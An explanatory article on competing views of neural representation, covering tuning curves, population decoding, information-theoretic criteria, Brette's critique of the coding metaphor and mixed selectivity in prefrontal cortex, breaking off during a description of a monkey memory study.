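# Encoding and dynamical views of neural representation

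## What is recorded and what "represent" can mean

Neural representation is the relation between activity in a nervous system and what that activity stands for, such as the tilt of an edge, the direction a head is facing, or a number held in memory. Neuroscientists use the idea to explain how an animal can act on things outside its skull. They mostly agree that the relation exists but disagree about what in the brain does the representing. Some think it is single cells that respond to particular features. Others think it is patterns across many cells, the way the activity of a whole population changes over time, or the connections that produce the activity. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted the word and many of the methods, and have inherited some of the disagreements.

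### Spikes, rates and recordings

A neuron signals to other neurons with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. One spike from a given cell looks much like the next, so any information has to be in the number of spikes and their timing. To get a firing rate, experimenters count the spikes in a window of time and divide by the window's length in seconds. They usually average over many repetitions of the same stimulus, because a neuron rarely responds in quite the same way twice. Counting and averaging discard the timing of individual spikes. A tuning curve plots the average rate against one property of the stimulus. For example, a cell in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes) might fire 40 spikes per second for a vertical edge, 15 for an edge tilted by 20 degrees and 2 for a horizontal one.

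For decades, the standard method was to lower a fine wire called a microelectrode next to a cell while an animal did a task, then move on to another cell. The wire sits outside the neuron and picks up voltage from several neighbours at once, so software has to sort the spikes by the shape of their waveforms and assign each to a presumed cell. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) note in *The geometry of cognition* that this sorting often needs correction by hand. Newer probes have many recording sites and can record hundreds or thousands of these presumed cells at once. A researcher who records one cell a day can combine the averages afterwards and treat them as a population, but cannot know which cells' activity rose and fell together on a single trial.

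Calcium imaging is another way to record many neurons at once. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so experimenters make the cells produce a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and film the cells through a microscope. They can see where each cell lies and can often find the same cells again weeks later. But the glow lags behind the spikes and fades slowly, so a burst of spikes blurs into one bright pulse.

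### Three neurons make a space

The activity of three neurons can be plotted in a state space, which has one axis for each neuron. If at some moment the neurons fire at 10, 40 and 25 spikes per second, the population's state is the point (10, 40, 25). A different stimulus puts the point somewhere else. If the response changes over the next half second, the point moves, and its path is called a trajectory. Three hundred neurons need three hundred axes, which nobody can picture, but distances and angles work the same way.

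Now suppose that C always fires at the average of the rates of A and B. Any two of the rates then determine the third, so every possible combination of the three lies on a plane. The dimensionality of the activity is two, although there are three neurons. If B also always fires at four times the rate of A, the possible combinations lie on a line, and the dimensionality is one. The plane and the line are both subspaces, flat sets of directions within the larger space.

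Real neurons are noisy and never obey such rules exactly, so the dimensionality of real data is a matter of judgement. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. When a handful of directions account for nearly all of the variation, researchers call the activity low-dimensional. Bayones and colleagues point out that the directions with the most variation can reflect little more than the progress of the trial, a change that happens whatever the stimulus, while the task variables appear in directions with less variation.

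A manifold is a surface, which may be curved, that the activity stays close to. When an animal turns its head through a full circle, the population state should return to where it started, and the simplest path that does so is a ring. A single number, the angle, locates any point on the ring, but the ring takes up at least two directions of state space, and more if it is warped. *Neural population geometry* (2021) summarises a result from Chaudhuri and colleagues, who found such a one-dimensional ring in mice. The ring was in the joint activity of cells in two brain regions, the postsubiculum and the anterodorsal thalamus, and they could read the animal's head direction from it.

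Researchers use "manifold" and "subspace" inconsistently. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of how the brain controls movement, uses "linear manifold" for what others call a subspace. Bayones and colleagues would call a flat structure found by a linear method a subspace. They would reserve "manifold" for a shape that recurs across sessions, animals or halves of the data, has some curvature or topology that a linear projection misses, and constrains what the population does. Their stricter usage is better, because principal component analysis returns flat directions from any data.

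### The linear decoder

A decoder is a procedure that estimates a variable from neural activity. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's rate by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. With weights of 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, and a threshold of zero, the point (10, 40, 25) gives −30, so the output is "horizontal"; a positive total would give "vertical". In state space the threshold is a flat plane, and the output depends on which side of it the point lies. To estimate a quantity such as an angle of tilt, experimenters use a weighted sum without a threshold. They fit the weights on trials where they know the stimulus, then measure accuracy on trials not used for fitting.

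Far more flexible decoders, including deep neural networks, often extract more information than linear ones. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* why many researchers still use linear decoders. A flexible decoder is the right tool for only measuring how much information the activity contains, provided it does not overfit. If the decoder is also supposed to model how the brain itself gets at the information, a linear decoder is more plausible, assuming a single downstream neuron or layer could compute the weighted sum.

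### Four properties of a representation

In *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence offered for claims that a neural response represents something. They find four properties at issue: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality, by which they mean use downstream. Three of these have information-theoretic definitions. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about it, in bits; a fair coin has one bit. The mutual information I between two variables is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Here, s is the feature of interest, r is the neural response and n is any other feature.

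An invented neuron illustrates the definitions. An experimenter shows it vertical and horizontal edges whose contrast is either faint or strong, with all four combinations equally common. The neuron stays silent for every horizontal edge. It always fires 10 spikes for a faint vertical edge and 40 for a strong one.

*Sensitivity* is I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Orientation has one bit of uncertainty here and the response removes all of it, so sensitivity is 1. A decoder with a single weight and a threshold at 5 spikes classifies every trial correctly.

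*Specificity* is I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the response's variation that the feature explains. The response is silence half the time and 10 or 40 spikes a quarter of the time each, so H(r) is 1.5 bits. One of those bits concerns orientation, so specificity is two thirds. The remaining half bit reflects contrast.

*Invariance* is 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). The bar means "given", so the ratio is the fraction of the response variation remaining at a fixed orientation that the other feature explains. For this neuron, contrast explains all of it, so invariance is 0. This becomes a problem when the set includes tilted edges, because a strong edge some way off vertical may also produce 10 spikes, and this cell's response alone would not distinguish it from a faint vertical edge.

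*Functionality* has no such formula, because whether the brain uses a response is a causal question. If someone cut the neuron's output fibre just beyond the cell body, the neuron would fire as before, the three numbers above would not change, and the decoder would still be right every time, but the cell would contribute nothing to what the animal sees or does. Pohl and colleagues give a less drastic example, a brain area that merely receives activity spilling over from a neighbour. The most direct test is to change r while keeping the stimulus and the task the same. Salzman, Britten and Newsome did this in 1990 in the middle temporal area, whose neurons respond to motion. When they stimulated cells that preferred one direction, the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

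In this example, then, decoding is perfect, but specificity is middling and there is no invariance or use. Decoding above chance does imply that specificity is above zero, since the two fractions have the same numerator, but it doesn't show how far above. A given decoder also sets only a lower bound on sensitivity, and a linear one can perform at chance while the response carries plenty of information in a nonlinear form. A decoder may also succeed on the wrong feature. In the paper's running example, researchers look for a representation of ripeness using a variety of apple that is red when ripe, and find a response to colour. They would have to separate the two features, for instance with apples that stay green when ripe, before they could claim anything about ripeness.

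Decoding also proves little for a more general reason. Information about the stimulus can stay the same or shrink along a causal chain, but it cannot grow. Any information about an object's category in a late visual area must therefore already be present, in some form, in the earlier areas that feed it, and a sophisticated enough decoder does find it there. The inferotemporal cortex, late in the visual pathway, differs from these areas because its neural populations respond specifically to category and hardly at all to properties like the object's orientation. If sensitivity were enough for representation, the early areas would represent nearly everything that later ones do.

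Real V1 neurons fall between the invented cell and the ideal. Pohl and colleagues report that contrast changes the height of the neurons' tuning curves but not their preferred orientation. (The width mostly stays the same too, though this may depend on what contrast the cell has adapted to.) Single cells therefore fail the test of invariance. Berens and colleagues nevertheless decoded orientation from V1 populations regardless of contrast, so whether r passes the test depends on whether it is one neuron or many. As for use, experimenters have predicted better than chance, from single V1 cells, which orientation a monkey would report on trials where the stimulus had none. This suggests that random fluctuations in V1 influence the percept, although some unrecorded activity could be driving both.

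None of this establishes how much of each property is enough. The preprint version, *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024), called the four properties desiderata. The journal version calls them "conceptual dimensions" and explicitly warns that no region of the space they span automatically counts as stronger evidence. A failure of invariance can also be ambiguous. If a response tracks a feature only during tasks that need it, the brain may be representing the feature only when it is useful.

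### What researchers mean by the word

Pohl and colleagues believe that neuroscientists already agree, implicitly, on what is characteristic of representation. A survey by Favela and Machery (2023), *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gives some reason to doubt this. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. Of the 736 people who completed the survey, the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States.

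Each respondent read four short descriptions of experiments in which brain activity responded to pictures, mainly of faces. They rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the activity *represented* the stimulus, *carried information* about it, *was about* it, *responded to* it, *processed* it or *identified* it. Three of the descriptions had two versions, shown to different people. One varied whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole brain area, another varied whether the area responded only to faces or also to houses, and the third varied whether the text gave only a correlation or also placed the area in a larger network that recognises faces. In the fourth description, an area that responds to faces responded once to a house, and respondents judged whether it had made a mistake.

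In the survey, neuroscientists and psychologists accepted "responded", "processed" and "carried information". For "represented", the average answer was "neither agree nor disagree", and answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting into two confident camps. It made almost no difference whether the question concerned one neuron or a whole area. Specificity made psychologists more willing to speak of representation but had no significant effect among neuroscientists, and membership of a larger network had no detectable effect on the use of "represented". Both groups declined to say that the area had misrepresented the house. Yet when asked directly whether cognition involves representations, the overwhelming majority said yes.

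Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is imprecise. The midpoint answers may instead reflect caution, since a paragraph about faces and a brain area is thin evidence. The network version counts against this reading because it added information about use and did not change the answers, although a diagram of connections is much weaker evidence than an experiment like Salzman's. The answers on misrepresentation are harder to attribute to caution. Most philosophers hold that a representation must be capable of error, as a map can be wrong about a city, whereas smoke is a sign of fire and cannot be wrong about it. Many neuroscientists seem to use "representation" for both kinds of thing.

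In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Middlebrooks (2025) brought Favela and Machery together with three critics. Rosa Cao, a philosopher who trained as a neuroscientist, rejects the survey's result, arguing that people use the word confidently in ways the survey did not capture. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, agrees that there is confusion and thinks it goes back to Hubel and Wiesel, who pioneered the study of single cells in visual cortex. He says the field began to call informational content in neurons "representation" and later used the same word to explain thought, where it means something else. Favela would drop the term. Machery has come to suspect that its vagueness is useful because it lets people in different fields talk to one another.

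There are four competing views of what "represent" means for neural systems. On the encoding view, a single neuron represents a particular feature by responding to it, and its tuning curve describes the code. On the mixed view, most cells respond to several variables at once, and information about any one variable lies in the pattern of activity across the population. On the dynamical view, the representation is the state of the whole population and its path through state space, including the states in which it settles and the subspaces in which it moves. On the stored-structure view, the representation lies in the network's connections, synaptic state and excitability, which produce activity only together with a context.

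## The view that neurons encode stimuli

The encoding view began in the 1920s, when the Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian and his Swedish colleague Yngve Zotterman hung weights from a frog's muscle and recorded from a nerve fibre connected to a stretch sensor inside it. A heavier weight made the spikes more frequent but didn't change their size. Adrian concluded that a sensory nerve signals the strength of a stimulus by its firing rate, which neuroscientists now call rate coding. He also found that the rate fell when a weight stayed in place, which physiologists call adaptation.

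Rate coding explains how a nerve could signal the intensity of a stimulus, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells that could signal what the stimulus was. They began recording in the primary visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s, and found that many cells fired strongly only for an edge at a particular place on the retina and a particular orientation. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that these cells are described well by a bell-shaped tuning curve that peaks at the cell's preferred orientation. Preferred orientations differ from cell to cell, so an edge at any orientation makes some cells fire strongly.

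Horace Barlow turned such findings into a general theory in 1972, in *Single units and sensation*. The paper reviewed two decades of recordings, including his own from the frog's retina. He had found cells there that fired vigorously when a spot about as large as a fly within striking distance moved through their patch of the visual field. Barlow's "neuron doctrine" was that perception depends on a few active cells in a large, mostly silent population. On this view, each active cell stands for something about as specific as a word does, and several cells together represent a scene, much as words combine into a sentence. A higher firing rate means greater certainty that the cell's feature is present.

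The recordings that best fit this view came from people. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the medial temporal lobe of patients with epilepsy to find where the seizures start. In a study published in 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed such patients pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. One cell in the hippocampus fired for different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other faces, animals or buildings. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, for a drawing of her, and for her written name. The name shares no visual features with her face, so the cell must have been responding to who she is. Quian Quiroga later called these "concept cells".

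It doesn't follow that each person or thing has its own cell. If only one of the many millions of cells in the region responded to Aniston, a few dozen electrodes would almost never find it, so many cells must respond to her. Each patient also saw only a small set of pictures, so a cell might have responded to others that weren't shown. The Aniston cell turned out to fire also for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Researchers disagree about how many neurons are anywhere near this selective.

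### Reading a population of tuned cells

A tuning curve leaves out the variation from trial to trial. The fuller description is a probability distribution, p(r|θ), the probability of the response r given the stimulus θ. Bayes' rule turns this description of encoding round for decoding:

p(θ|r) = p(r|θ) p(θ) / p(r)

Here p(θ), the prior, is how often the stimulus occurs, and p(r) is how often the response occurs across all stimuli. Suppose a cell fires more than ten spikes on 80 per cent of trials when dots drift to the right, and on 20 per cent when they drift to the left. If both directions are equally common and the cell fires more than ten spikes, the probability that the dots drifted right is 80 per cent. If only one trial in ten has rightward motion, that probability falls to 31 per cent, so left is the better guess.

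Mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty from the previous section, has a formula in the same terms:

I(r;θ) = Σ p(r,θ) log₂ [ p(r,θ) / ( p(r) p(θ) ) ]

The sum runs over every pairing of a response with a stimulus, and p(r,θ) is the probability that the two occur together. If response and stimulus are unrelated, p(r,θ) equals p(r) p(θ), so every logarithm is zero and the information is zero. For the cell above, with both directions equally common, the four pairings have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the sum is 0.28 bits. A perfect cell would give one bit, so a decoder can be right four times in five with little more than a quarter of the available information.

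A single cell's firing rate is usually ambiguous in another way. A cell with a preferred direction of 45 degrees fires equally for motion at 30 and at 60 degrees, because both are 15 degrees away. A second cell with a different preference can distinguish the two, and a population can give a precise estimate even though each cell is broadly tuned. For example, suppose eight cells have preferred directions 45 degrees apart, where 0 is rightward and 90 is upward. Each fires at 30 spikes per second plus 20 times the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction. The stimulus moves at 60 degrees.

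A population vector is the sum of one arrow per cell, each pointing in the cell's preferred direction and as long as the cell's firing rate. The table gives each cell's rate, rounded to a whole number, and the rightward and upward parts of its arrow.

| Preferred direction | Spikes per second | Rightward part | Upward part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 40 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| 45° | 49 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 90° | 47 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
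| 135° | 35 | −24.7 | 24.7 |
| 180° | 20 | −20.0 | 0.0 |
| 225° | 11 | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| 270° | 13 | 0.0 | −13.0 |
| 315° | 25 | 17.7 | −17.7 |

The parts add up to about 40 rightward and 68 upward, an arrow that points at just under 60 degrees. No cell in the population has a preferred direction of 60. Someone who looked only at the most active cell would answer 45, and if that cell happened to fire 42 spikes on one trial instead of 49, the answer would jump to 90. The population vector would move by less than two degrees. (The method needs preferred directions that are evenly spread. If most cells preferred upward motion, the estimate would lean upward.)

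The same eight cells illustrate Fisher information, which measures how sharply the response changes when the stimulus changes slightly. Kriegeskorte and Wei give the formula for a cell whose spike count has a variance equal to its mean (Poisson noise): the squared slope of the tuning curve divided by the rate. The slope is zero at the top of a tuning curve. The most active cell in the table is near its peak, so it contributes very little information for distinguishing motion at 60 degrees from motion at 61. The cell that prefers 315 degrees fires half as much but contributes about 28 times more, because the stimulus falls on the steep side of its curve. If the noise in different cells is independent, their contributions add up. Over one second, the total here implies that no unbiased decoder can have a typical error below about 7 degrees, and the population vector's typical error is about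 8.

This arithmetic fits poorly with Barlow's idea that a high firing rate means certainty, because moderately active cells can matter most for telling apart two similar stimuli. The population version of the view therefore keeps the tuning curves but drops the close tie between one cell's activity and one perception.

### Efficient coding and prosthetic decoding

Barlow had also asked, in 1961, why sensory cells have the tuning they have. His answer, the efficient coding hypothesis, was that they pack as much information as possible into a limited number of spikes. The optic nerve is the obvious example of limited capacity, since everything the eye sends to the brain has to go through it. A limited code should use its capacity where it is most useful. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that a code that maximises mutual information represents common stimuli more precisely than rare ones.

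Simon Laughlin tested a version of this in 1981 on cells in the fly's eye. A cell has a limited range of responses, and it conveys the most information when it uses every part of that range equally often. If half of the contrasts in the fly's surroundings fall within a narrow band, that band should take up half of the response range. Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes, worked out the ideal response curve, and found that the cells' real curve was close to it. This strongly supports the encoding view because he derived the prediction from the scenes, without fitting it to the cells. But Brette (2019) points out in *Neural coding* that species living in the same surroundings can have quite different colour vision, even with different numbers of colour dimensions, so the statistics of the surroundings can't be the whole explanation.

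The encoding view's practical success has come from decoding movement. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues devised the population vector for the motor cortex of monkeys, where cells have preferred reaching directions. Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported in 2006 that a paralysed man could move a cursor using signals from electrodes in his motor cortex, and in 2012 that a woman who could not use her limbs had used a robotic arm to pick up a bottle and drink from it. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues decoded a paralysed woman's attempts at speech into text at about 62 words per minute.

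Brain-computer interfaces show that spikes carry usable information about what a person is trying to do. They are weaker evidence about how the brain uses that information. Engineers fit the decoder by asking for particular movements or sentences and recording the activity that follows, so they know both the activity and what it corresponds to. No part of the brain has both pieces of information in this way.

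### When the experimenter stops holding things fixed

Romain Brette, a neuroscientist at the Institut de la Vision in Paris, accepts that spikes vary with stimuli but denies that this makes them a code in any sense that could explain perception. He argues this in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed in 2019 with more than two dozen commentaries and his response.

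His first objection is that a neural code depends on details of the experiment that are not in the spikes. For example, an auditory neuron might fire 10 spikes for a quiet sound straight ahead, 20 for one 45 degrees to the right and 30 for one far to the right, and twice as many for a loud sound at each location. An experimenter who uses only quiet sounds will get a clean tuning curve for location and decode location perfectly. Outside the laboratory, 20 spikes could come from a quiet sound at 45 degrees or a loud one straight ahead. The experimenter could rule out the loud sound because she had set the volume.

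Dobromir Rahnev, a psychologist who sides with Brette, puts this in the notation of probability. He argues in *The Bayesian brain* that the response to a tilted bar is really p(r|S,Θ), where S is the tilt and Θ is everything else that affects the firing, such as the bar's size and colour, the lighting, attention, arousal and the animal's metabolism. To recover the tilt by Bayes' rule, a brain would have to average over all possible combinations of these other factors, and Rahnev thinks that for many kinds of response no real brain could do the computation.

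One commentary, by Schultz and Gava, defined a neural code as just the set of rules by which events in the world map onto neural activity. Heart cells fire faster when an animal runs faster, but Schultz and Gava denied that a reasonable analysis would call this a code for running speed. Brette replied that their definition gives no reason to exclude it. Specificity, as Pohl and colleagues define it, gives part of a reason, because fear and heat also speed up the heart. But Brette's point is that many sensory neurons are unspecific too.

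The natural reply is that other neurons carry the missing variable. A second cell could be added to the example, with the opposite preference for location. For a quiet sound, it fires 10 spikes when the source is straight ahead and 5 when it is 45 degrees to the right. Like the first cell, it fires twice as many spikes for a loud sound. A loud sound straight ahead now produces 20 spikes from each cell, while a quiet sound to the right produces 20 from the first and 5 from the second. Together, the two counts distinguish loudness from location, which neither count can do alone. In their commentary, Lehky and Sereno similarly proposed replacing single responses with patterns across many cells. Brette answered that a list of numbers has no more structure than one number, so moving to populations changes nothing essential.

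That answer concerns whether a pattern can represent anything at all, so it doesn't rescue the first objection, which was that the spike count leaves the stimulus ambiguous. A second cell removes that ambiguity. Berens and colleagues' decoding of orientation regardless of contrast, described above, is an example. A decoder also doesn't have to compute Rahnev's average explicitly. If it learns its weights from trials on which loudness, lighting and attention all vary, the weights will allow for them. The population reply therefore succeeds against the first objection, provided that the cells' responses separate the relevant variables and the learning covers the conditions the animal will meet. The objection still counts against anyone who reads a single tuning curve as a fixed dictionary entry. Kriegeskorte and Wei defend tuning curves as a useful first description, but similarly warn against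 treating them as a mechanism.

### Who knows the correspondence?

Suppose the population's activity identifies the stimulus unambiguously. Brette argues in *What is computational neuroscience?* that the activity still reveals the stimulus only to an outside observer, who can see both the stimulus and the spikes and knows how they correspond. An animal has only the spikes, like a telegraph operator who hears three short taps but can't read them as an S because she hasn't learned Morse code. In a supportive commentary, Mirski and Bickhard conclude that anything that interprets a code must already represent what the code stands for, so a theory of representation that begins with codes needs a second representation to explain the first, a third to explain the second, and so on.

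Rahnev sees the same problem with the idea that the brain literally applies Bayes' rule. The brain would need to have p(r|S) for every possible stimulus in advance, but an infant has neither the list of stimuli nor the probabilities.

Adaptation is an example of this problem. When a stimulus stays constant, many sensory neurons gradually fire less, so 20 spikes can correspond to one brightness at first and another a little later. Researchers often explain adaptation as a way to transmit more information about changes in the stimulus. Brette objects that only a reader who knows how the code has shifted can use the extra information. The experimenter knows this because she controlled the light. To show that the animal benefits, researchers would have to show that later stages of its brain compensate precisely for the shift without separate access to the stimulus.

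De-Wit and colleagues granted much of this. They agreed that researchers focus too much on what an experimenter can decode and proposed asking what the brain could decode instead. Brette thinks "decode" loses its meaning in this proposal, since a decoder turns a signal back into the original message and the brain does not turn its spikes back into angles or decibels. Lehky and Sereno suggested that content might lie in the relations between population responses, so that a brain could treat two faces as similar because their patterns are similar, with no outside key. Brette answered that the observer is still the one who notices the similarity, since two patterns can be alike without anything in the brain representing that they are.

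Randy Gallistel used animal behaviour to argue that brains contain codes. Some animals navigate by the sun, which moves through the day. He reasoned that to hold a course, such an animal's brain must subtract the sun's current compass direction from the direction of travel, so it must have a code for each. Brette and Rahnev both distinguish between behaving *as if* the brain performs a calculation and really performing it, which offers an answer to Gallistel. The behaviour shows that the animal takes account of the sun's movement, but not that any activity in its brain corresponds to the two angles and their difference.

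A better reply starts from the genetic code, which another commentator, Merker, gave as his example of a code in the strict sense. Triplets of nucleotides specify amino acids, and the cell's machinery builds proteins from them. This requires no understanding of the code, because evolution has shaped the machinery so that each triplet has the right effect. Downstream neurons could likewise "read" a population if evolution and learning had given them connections that turn its activity into suitable behaviour. This stops the regress, because the last neurons in the chain only have to react to their input.

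Brette can accept most of that. In his response he looks favourably on Paul Cisek's notion of "pragmatic representations", activity that mediates an animal's interactions with the world instead of describing it. But this notion gives up the encoding view's starting point, since the activity's effects make it a representation, rather than the correspondence between stimulus and spikes. The replies therefore meet the second objection only when they appeal to how the activity is used as well as what it correlates with, and not when they rest on decodability or similarity alone.

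Brette gives an example of what happens without that addition. The lateral superior olive is a cluster of brainstem cells that helps locate high-pitched sounds. For decades researchers held that its neurons encode the difference in loudness between the two ears, because their firing rates rise and fall with it. In 2018 Franken and colleagues reported that experimenters had been recording from the wrong cells. These were interneurons, which act locally, while the principal cells that project to other areas fire only briefly, when a sound comes from the side. Brette blames the coding metaphor for the mistake. Researchers could record from the wrong cells under any theory, but the tuning curves looked so convincing that for a long time few people asked where the cells sent their output.

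### Messages and coupled parts

Brette's last objection applies even if every code has a suitable reader. Communication runs one way, since reading a message does not change what the sender wrote. He compares a brain that worked like this to a bureaucracy, in which one official looks at an image and fills in a form headed "orientation", and another picks it up at some unspecified time, applies a rule and fills in the next form. Neurons, by contrast, act on each other continually and in both directions, and a spike's effect depends on when it arrives. In *Philosophy of the Spike* (2015), Brette made a related objection to rate coding. He argued that the useful question is whether rates or spike times have the causal role, and he found almost no support for rates. Even muscle control, once the standard example of rate coding, was found to depend on spike timing in several animals.

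Several commentators pointed to experiments in which researchers change neural activity directly. Huetz and colleagues noted that stimulating the auditory nerve makes people hear sounds and that stimulating the visual cortex biases what they see. Jones and Kording wanted more such interventions, and Gulli proposed a checklist of tests for causation. Brette answered with the example of a parking lot that has ten spaces for twelve employees. People who arrive early find a space, and anyone who starts arriving earlier will find one too, so observation and intervention both indicate that arriving early causes success. The boss concludes that everyone should get up earlier, but if they all did, two of them would still have no space. The intervention correctly predicts what happens to one person when the others stay the same, but it gives the wrong idea of how the lot works.

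This is a good answer to the claim that intervention is enough to explain a system, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from stimulation. Salzman, Britten and Newsome showed that motion-sensitive cells affect a monkey's judgement, and any theory of the whole system has to be consistent with this finding.

Barack and Jaegle replied more directly that a loop can consist of one-way links, so a relation of encoding and decoding between each pair of parts is compatible with circular causation overall. Brette first countered that nobody uses the metaphor that way, since researchers say that neurons encode features of the world, not each other. He then described three gears, each touching the other two. Any two could turn together, but the three can't turn at all, because neighbouring gears must rotate in opposite directions and three in a ring cannot all do so. Studying the gears one pair at a time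 would not reveal this.

Barack and Jaegle are right that coding and circular causation are compatible. The gear example is consistent with this, since someone who knew how each pair moved and how all three were connected could work out that they would jam. But the example does show that the explanation lies in how the gears are arranged, which a list of what each part encodes leaves out. The replies therefore answer the third objection as a claim that coding and circular causation exclude each other, but not as a claim about what explains behaviour.

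Brette's example of the alternative is the stretch reflex. A sensory neuron fires when the muscle lengthens and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. Brette says one can explain this without looking for a code for length or a subtraction of actual from desired length, by showing that the neurons and muscle together settle at a stable point and return to it after a disturbance. But showing this requires knowing how strongly the sensory neuron fires at each degree of stretch. That relation is a tuning curve, so it is part of the explanation even if no one calls it a message.

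Treating neural activity as a message is more useful where signals travel mostly in one direction. Brette concedes that communication is a fair model where light becomes electrical current in the eye, and to some extent for the optic nerve, where only a few fibres run back to the retina. In both places, questions about noise and redundancy make sense, and efficient coding has had its clearest successes. He resists extending the model to object categories such as "tree", which the brain may construct and which may not exist in the world as properties to be transmitted. It is also much harder to identify a sender and a receiver in the cortex, since most areas that receive fibres from another area send fibres back to it.

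## The view that information is mixed across a population

The eight direction cells in the previous section together signal a direction, but each still has a label, its preferred direction. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) keep the idea that neurons carry information about the world but give up the labels. Their main example is the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning and following rules. Many cells there respond to combinations, such as a particular picture under a particular rule. Such a cell responds the same way whenever the combination recurs, so its response isn't noise. But several combinations may produce the same firing rate, and telling them apart requires the activity of other cells.

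It is hard to believe that prefrontal cells are strictly specialised. When monkeys learn a demanding task, about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal cells respond to something in it. If each cell could do only one job, two or three tasks would occupy every cell in the region. How common such cells are elsewhere in the cortex is disputed. Fusi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that mixing increases what the rest of the brain can do with the information.

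### Pure, linear and nonlinear selectivity

Suppose a monkey sees either a circle (S = 0) or a square (S = 1) while one of two rules applies (C = 0 or C = 1). *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cells by how these two variables combine to produce the firing rate r.

A cell with pure selectivity responds to only one variable:

r = 10 + 20S

It fires at 10 spikes per second for a circle and 30 for a square, whatever the rule. A cell with linear mixed selectivity responds to both, and their effects add up:

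r = 10 + 20S + 5C

Changing the rule from 0 to 1 adds 5 spikes per second whichever shape is on the screen. In a cell with nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of one variable depends on the other:

r = 10 + 20SC

This cell fires at 30 spikes per second for a square under rule 1, and at 10 in the other three conditions.

To classify a real cell, researchers fit its firing rate with a weighted sum of the variables, then add products such as SC and check whether the prediction improves on trials they left out of the fit. The result depends on which variables they choose. Tye and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is a linear mixed cell if the variables are "written praise" and "spoken praise", and a pure cell if the variable is "praise". The number of dimensions the population's activity occupies doesn't depend on this choice.

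### The exclusive-or problem

Now suppose the monkey must look left for a circle and right for a square under rule 0, and the reverse under rule 1. The correct answer is "right" when exactly one of S and C equals 1. Logicians call this relation exclusive or (XOR).

If one purely selective cell has activity equal to S and another has activity equal to C, the four conditions form the corners of a square in their state space. A downstream neuron acting as a linear decoder fires for some corners and stays silent for the rest. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide the corners like this, and a straight line can produce 14 of them. Two put all the corners on the same side, eight cut off a single corner, and four separate one edge of the square from the opposite edge. The two it cannot produce are XOR and its negation, which group diagonally opposite corners together.

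Adding more pure or linear mixed cells would not help. For the linear mixed cell above, the rates are 10 and 35 at one pair of opposite corners and 30 and 15 at the other, so both pairs add up to 45. The two totals are equal for every pure or linear mixed cell, and so for any weighted sum of such cells. A decoder therefore cannot have both corners of one pair above its threshold and both corners of the other pair below it.

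Adding a single cell that responds only to a square under rule 1 solves the problem. The decoder can then give weights of 1 to the first two cells and −2 to this conjunction cell, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Condition | S cell | C cell | Conjunction cell | Weighted sum | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, rule 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| Square, rule 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |
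| Circle, rule 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Square, rule 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Left |

The conjunction cell lifts one corner of the square off its plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron and span three dimensions. A plane can separate the corners of a tetrahedron in any way, so all 16 groupings are possible.

With more variables, most groupings soon need nonlinear mixing. Three binary variables give 8 conditions and 256 groupings, and a linear decoder reading pure cells can produce 104 of them. Four variables give 65,536 groupings, and such a decoder can produce 1,882, or less than 3 per cent. A linear decoder can produce every grouping from a population of mixed cells, but only if different cells respond to different combinations, because copies of the same conjunction cell add no more dimensions than one.

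The brain could get this variety from random connections, without a precise wiring plan. Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010), in *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*, modelled networks whose response to a stimulus depended on the current rule. Cells that received random connections from both the cells that held the rule and those that signalled the stimulus had suitable mixed selectivity. On average, a network needed only about three times as many of these randomly connected cells as it would have needed if they had been specially designed, and the number grew in proportion to the number of events and rules.

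Even so, a brain cannot mix all variables together. Tye and colleagues point out that 20 binary variables have more than a million combinations, and that full mixing requires about as many cells. But if one task uses ten of the variables and another uses the other ten, mixing within each task requires only about 2,000 cells. Some mechanism then has to select the variables that matter for the current task.

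### Monkeys remembering pictures

The main experimental support for this view comes from a 2013 analysis, led by Rigotti, of recordings from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different pictures from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. After a delay, it either judged whether a new sequence matched the first (recognition) or looked at the two pictures in their original order (recall). The twelve possible ordered pairs and two kinds of memory test made 24 conditions. Rigotti and colleagues combined a little over 200 neurons from many sessions into one population.

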